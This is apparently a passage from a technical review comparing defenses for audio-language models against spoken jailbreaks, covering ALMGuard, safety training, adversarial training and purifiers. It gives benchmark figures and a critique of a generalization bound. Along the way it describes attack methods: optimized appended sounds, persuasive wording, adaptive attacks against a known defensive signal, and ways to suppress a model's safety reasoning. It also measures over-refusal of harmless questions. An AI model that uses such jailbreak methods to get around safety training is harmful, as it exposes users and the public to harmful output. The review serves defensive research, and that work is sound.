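A fixed purifier, such as added noise or compression, works with any model, even one the defender can reach only through a provider's interface. A defender with more access can optimize a signal for a particular model and add it to every recording. They can also train the model on attacked or noisy recordings, or train it to refuse harmful spoken requests. These methods need different amounts of data and computation, and they stop different attacks.

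### ALMGuard: a signal that triggers refusals

Most purifiers try to disrupt the attacker's signal. In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead add a defensive signal, an approach that Feng and colleagues call defensive activation. They assume that a safety-trained model already tends to refuse harmful requests, and that the right signal can bring out this tendency even during an attack. They use the model's gradients to search for a single signal that makes the model answer many attacked recordings with a fixed refusal sentence. They then add this signal to the mel spectrogram of every input, without changing the model's weights.

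A signal this strong can also damage the words. It may change each spectrogram value by up to 0.5, which in Whisper's usual scaling is 20 dB, or a hundredfold change in energy. Jin and colleagues therefore confine it to the frequency bands that matter most for refusals and least for speech recognition. For each band f, they measure how strongly small changes affect the refusal loss (gˢ) and the transcription loss (gᵃ), then rank the bands by

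$$s_f = \frac{g^s_f}{g^a_f + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On most models they keep the 48 highest-ranked bands out of 128. Without this restriction, the signal raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.85% to 26.85%. With it, the rate was 8.70%, and the success rate of the AdvWave attack was 3.1% either way.

### Six attacks on four models

The abstract of *ALMGuard* reports that average attack success fell to 4.6% across four models. That figure covers only AdvWave, one of the three attacks used to optimize the signal. Across all six attacks tested, average success fell from 41.6% to 14.6%.

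Three of the six attacks optimize sound. AdvWave appends a sound to the request, the attack by Gupta and colleagues puts a universal sound before it, and a variant of AdvWave places a perturbation under the speech. PAIR and PAP use persuasive wording that a synthetic voice reads aloud, and ICA adds written examples of harmful answers. Jin and colleagues optimized ALMGuard on AdvWave, its variant and PAIR.

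They compared ALMGuard with three purifiers and two prompts. One prompt reminds the model to behave responsibly, and the other gives two examples of refusals. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four models.

| Defense | AdvWave | AdvWave variant | Gupta and colleagues | PAIR | PAP | ICA | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 68.5% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 41.2% | 18.3% | 41.6% |
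| Gaussian noise | 15.0% | 22.4% | 15.4% | 35.5% | 42.9% | 21.2% | 25.4% |
| Smoothing | 18.4% | 36.9% | 20.5% | 34.1% | 42.8% | 17.7% | 28.4% |
| Resampling | 21.5% | 41.3% | 11.1% | 35.9% | 42.6% | 17.5% | 28.3% |
| Reminder prompt | 20.6% | 36.8% | 20.9% | 28.3% | 35.9% | 9.0% | 25.3% |
| Example refusals | 22.3% | 27.7% | 20.2% | 24.7% | 32.4% | 2.3% | 21.6% |
| ALMGuard | 4.6% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 10.9% | 14.6% |

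The purifiers weakened the optimized sounds but did little against persuasive wording. ALMGuard worked better than the purifiers against every attack, but the example refusals worked better than ALMGuard against the three that rely on words.

ALMGuard's lead over noise varies widely between models. On Qwen2-Audio, AdvWave succeeded on 3.7% of requests with noise as the defense and 3.1% with ALMGuard, a difference of three requests out of 520. On Llama-Omni, it succeeded on 54.8% with noise and 2.9% with ALMGuard. Llama-Omni alone accounts for about 70% of ALMGuard's lead across all six attacks.

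The comparison also favors ALMGuard because Jin and colleagues optimized it against some of the test attacks but gave each purifier one fixed setting. Some of these settings were mild, such as resampling to 14,000 samples per second, which removes only frequencies above 7 kHz.

### The effect on ordinary requests

On Qwen2-Audio, ALMGuard lowered the average score for answers to ordinary audio questions from 6.25 to 5.69 out of 10. This is a 9% loss, about the same as noise caused, though Jin and colleagues call it negligible. ALMGuard harmed transcription less than noise did, which raised the word error rate to 12.14%. On Lyra-Base, ALMGuard slightly improved both transcription and answers.

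The score for answers fell most on Qwen2.5-Omni, from 7.26 to 6.02, where ALMGuard needed all 128 bands to weaken attacks such as PAIR. The example refusals protected this model almost as well, with an average attack success rate of 21.5% compared with ALMGuard's 20.7%, and its answers scored 7.71. But on Qwen2-Audio, the reminder prompt raised the word error rate to 33.12%, probably because the model refused to transcribe ordinary speech.

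None of these scores counts refusals of harmless requests separately. A defender using a signal optimized to trigger refusals would need that count, especially for harmless questions that contain alarming words.

### When the attacker knows the signal

Jin and colleagues tested ALMGuard on Llama-Omni against an adaptive attacker, who added the ALMGuard signal at every step while optimizing AdvWave's appended sound. ALMGuard reduced the attack's success rate by only 11.9%. If that figure is in percentage points, the success rate was about 66%, compared with 2.9% when the attacker ignored the defense. Adaptive attacks on the other five defenses succeeded more than 70% of the time.

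This result is unsurprising because the signal is the same for every recording. Adding a known constant to the spectrogram doesn't block gradients, so the attacker can optimize against the protected model much as they would against the original. Keeping the signal secret would make this harder, but the highest-ranked bands overlapped considerably across the four models, so an attacker might be able to build a useful imitation of the signal from an open model.

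### What the generalization bound assumes

Jin and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that ALMGuard should work on attacks it hasn't seen. Let R̂ be the average refusal loss on n attacked training recordings, and R the average loss on attacks in real use. With probability at least 1 − α,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

This standard result about averages requires the training recordings to be independent random draws from the attacks the system will face. The researchers instead chose three attacks and applied them to the same 50 requests. Real attackers also choose their methods after a defense appears, so the defense can change the mix of attacks. In the adaptive test, the attacks no longer came from the training distribution, and ALMGuard stopped few of them.

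The paper's results on new attacks also depend on how closely those attacks resemble the training attacks. The sound by Gupta and colleagues, like AdvWave, is optimized and added to the request, and its success rate fell from 29.3% to 1.9%. The success rate of PAP, which relies on persuasion, fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%.

The bound also requires the signal to be fixed before anyone looks at the n recordings, but Jin and colleagues optimized the signal on those recordings. A defender could correct this by measuring the loss on new recordings, but the bound would still guarantee little about refusals. For 150 recordings and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.11. The loss is scaled by the size of the vocabulary, so with 150,000 tokens, 0.11 corresponds to a typical probability of about 27% for each token of the refusal. At that probability, the 11-token refusal sentence would have less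 than one chance in a million of appearing in full. The model might refuse in other words, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

### Safety training on spoken requests

Safety training deals with the requests that a purifier leaves untouched. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, trained three generations of Qwen models to refuse plainly spoken harmful questions without refusing harmless ones that sound similar. They used 700 harmful questions and made a harmless version of each by changing a few words. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them.

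Their method works on the vector that a model computes just before the first word of its answer. They estimate how this vector differs between harmful questions that the model refuses and harmless questions that it answers. They keep the parts of the difference that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I", as in "I'm sorry". Training then moves the vectors for harmful questions in that direction and those for harmless questions in the opposite direction, and penalizes large changes to the weights.

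The table shows the results before and after training. Qwen-Audio can't answer recordings without accompanying text, so it has no figure for audio alone.

| Model | Harmful answers, audio alone | Harmful answers, audio with text | Harmless questions refused | Chat score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | – | 56.65% → 7.54% | 1.14% → 2.51% | 6.03 → 5.43 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.17% → 2.40% | 28.11% → 5.94% | 1.31% → 2.06% | 6.86 → 6.83 |
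| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.63% → 1.66% | 10.0% → 2.06% | 1.66% → 2.17% | 5.59 → 5.53 |

Whether fine-tuning makes a model safer depends on how it is done. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on complete answers from an existing safety collection, the rate of harmful answers to audio alone rose from 6.17% to 19.83%. Training the model on only the first word of each answer, using the paired questions, reduced the rate to 1.31%, but the model then refused 10.11% of harmless questions.

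Feng and colleagues describe training-based defenses as requiring resource-intensive fine-tuning and large amounts of data. Yang and colleagues' training-based defense, however, needed only 1,400 spoken questions and about 35 minutes on two A100 graphics processors. They designed it for plain harmful questions and caution that audio jailbreaks may still work against it.

### Adversarial training

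In 2025, Alexos, Peri and colleagues tested adversarial training on two models that combine a speech encoder with Flan-T5 (*Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*). They alternated between training each model to refuse harmful requests altered by an attack, using 4 hours of speech, and training it on ordinary questions, using 150 hours.

They then optimized new perturbations against each finished model for 66 harmful requests held out of training. The table gives the share of safe answers from the larger model, whose language model has 3 billion parameters.

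| Training | No attack | White-box attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 59.1% | 12.1% |
| Safety training on the same harmful requests | 97.0% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71.2% |

Safety training almost eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the attack still succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate to 28.8%. The smaller model benefited less, and at most 33.3% of its answers under attack were safe.

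These figures probably understate the remaining risk. The judge caught only 65% of the unsafe answers that human annotators identified. It labeled 19 of the adversarially trained model's 66 answers unsafe. If it missed unsafe answers at the same rate and never flagged a safe one, the true number would be about 29, or 44%. The researchers also tested the model with the same type of attack they used to train it.

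Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary safety training. If half of the 100 training epochs used attacked recordings, and each attack took 50 steps, then just creating the attacks for 6,600 harmful recordings would require about 16.5 million gradient calculations.

Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, avoid much of this computation by disturbing the model's internal activations during training instead of optimizing new audio. They trained Qwen2-Audio to write out its reasoning before answering, including reasoning about whether a request is safe. Their training objective is

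$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \le \rho}\; \alpha f_\varepsilon(w; D_{\text{safety}}) + (1-\alpha) f(w; D_{\text{benign}})$$

Here w is the model's weights, f is the training loss, and α balances safety against ordinary tasks. ε shifts the activations in the direction that most weakens safety, up to a limit ρ, so the model has to learn reasoning that remains safe under this shift. The training used only 1,000 safety examples and 2,000 ordinary ones.

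Huang and colleagues re-optimized AdvWave's appended sound for each trained model. This table shows the share of answers that were harmful for different lengths of that sound.

| Training | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reasoning training | 26.25% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Rebellion | 1.25% | 8.75% | 28.75% | 32.5% |

The original Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers 90% of the time with the 3-second sound. Rebellion also reduced harmful answers to reworded requests from 68.55% to 0%, while standard reasoning training reduced them only to 50.56%. Both kinds of training raised accuracy on mathematics and biology questions, but Huang and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless requests.

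The percentages suggest a test of 80 recordings, so 1.25% would be a single harmful answer. The attack may also have been too narrow. It was designed to make the model skip its reasoning and begin by agreeing, and with the 12-second sound, 65% of the answers began that way. In many of them, the model then returned to its safety reasoning and refused. An attacker who knew this could try to suppress the later reasoning too, which might raise the success rate.

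### Choosing between the methods

The table lists the requirements and results. The figures in the last two rows come from different models, requests and judges, so small differences between columns mean little.

| | Fixed purifier | ALMGuard | Adversarial training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Incoming audio | Gradients to design the signal, spectrogram to add it | Model weights | Model weights |
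| Training data | None for most methods | 50 requests under three attacks | 3,000 examples (Huang and colleagues) to 154 hours of speech (Alexos and colleagues) | 1,400 spoken questions (Yang and colleagues) |
| Added time per request | About a millisecond for noise, seconds for diffusion | Very little | None, unless the model reasons first | None, unless the model reasons first |
| Success of an attacker who knows the defense | 68.2% for noise at 24 dB (Peri and colleagues) | About 66% | 28.8% (Alexos and colleagues), 1.25–32.5% (Huang and colleagues) | 51.5% (Alexos and colleagues), 26.25–90% (Huang and colleagues) |
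| Plain harmful requests | No improvement expected | Not tested | 0% harmful on the larger model and 9.3% on the smaller (Alexos and colleagues), 0% (Huang and colleagues) | 2.4% harmful on Qwen2-Audio (Yang and colleagues) |

Adversarial training has the best results against informed attackers on audio-language models, though AudioPure outperformed it against white-box attacks on spoken digits. A defender who can't change the model's weights can't use adversarial training, but can add a purifier or a prompt. With access to the model's internals, they can also adjust its activations while it runs, as *SARSteer* and Djanibekov et al. propose.

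The methods also differ in how quickly a defender can respond to a new attack. A defender who changes a purifier's setting has to test it again, and one who uses ALMGuard has to optimize a new signal. ALMGuard's developers optimized the original signal on one graphics processor. Retraining can change any of the model's answers, so the developer has to repeat the tests of safety and ordinary performance before releasing the new weights.

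### Combining purification with training

Safety training complements purification because a successful purifier leaves the model with a plain harmful request. As the purifier improves, the remaining risk depends more on whether the model refuses such requests. Suppose a purifier removes 90% of attacks, and the rest always succeed. If the model answers 6.17% of plain requests harmfully, as Qwen2-Audio did before Yang and colleagues' training, the overall rate is 15.6%. With the 2.40% they measured after training, the overall rate falls to 12.2%. If the purifier removed 99% of attacks, the same training would cut the overall rate by more than half, from 7.1% to 3.4%.

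Training a model to tolerate noise could also let the defender add more of it. In Olivier and Raj's tests, training on noisy speech more than halved the word error rate of the smoothed speech recognizer. A defender could use that improvement to keep transcripts accurate, or give up some of it to add louder noise. Louder noise would also extend the guarantee from randomized smoothing, but only if the share of safe answers stayed high. The defender would have to check that share, because a model that recognizes words better through noise may also respond to more attacks through it.

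The benefit of adding a purifier to an adversarially trained model is harder to predict. An attacker would have to find a perturbation that survives purification and also fools the trained model, which could be much harder than doing either alone. But a model trained on unpurified attacks may handle the purifier's artifacts badly. Training with the purifier in place would reduce that problem, but would require running the purifier at every attack step.

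Peri and colleagues combined safety training with purification, training all four of their models to refuse spoken harmful requests before adding noise. They didn't test noise on a model without that training, so their results don't separate the two effects. Alexos and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with provable defenses, and Jin and colleagues suggest adding ALMGuard to other defenses, but neither team tested its suggestion. Huang and colleagues also tested their trained model without a purifier.

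A useful experiment would compare the original model and the trained model, each with and without a purifier. Researchers would need to optimize new attacks against each of the four combinations.
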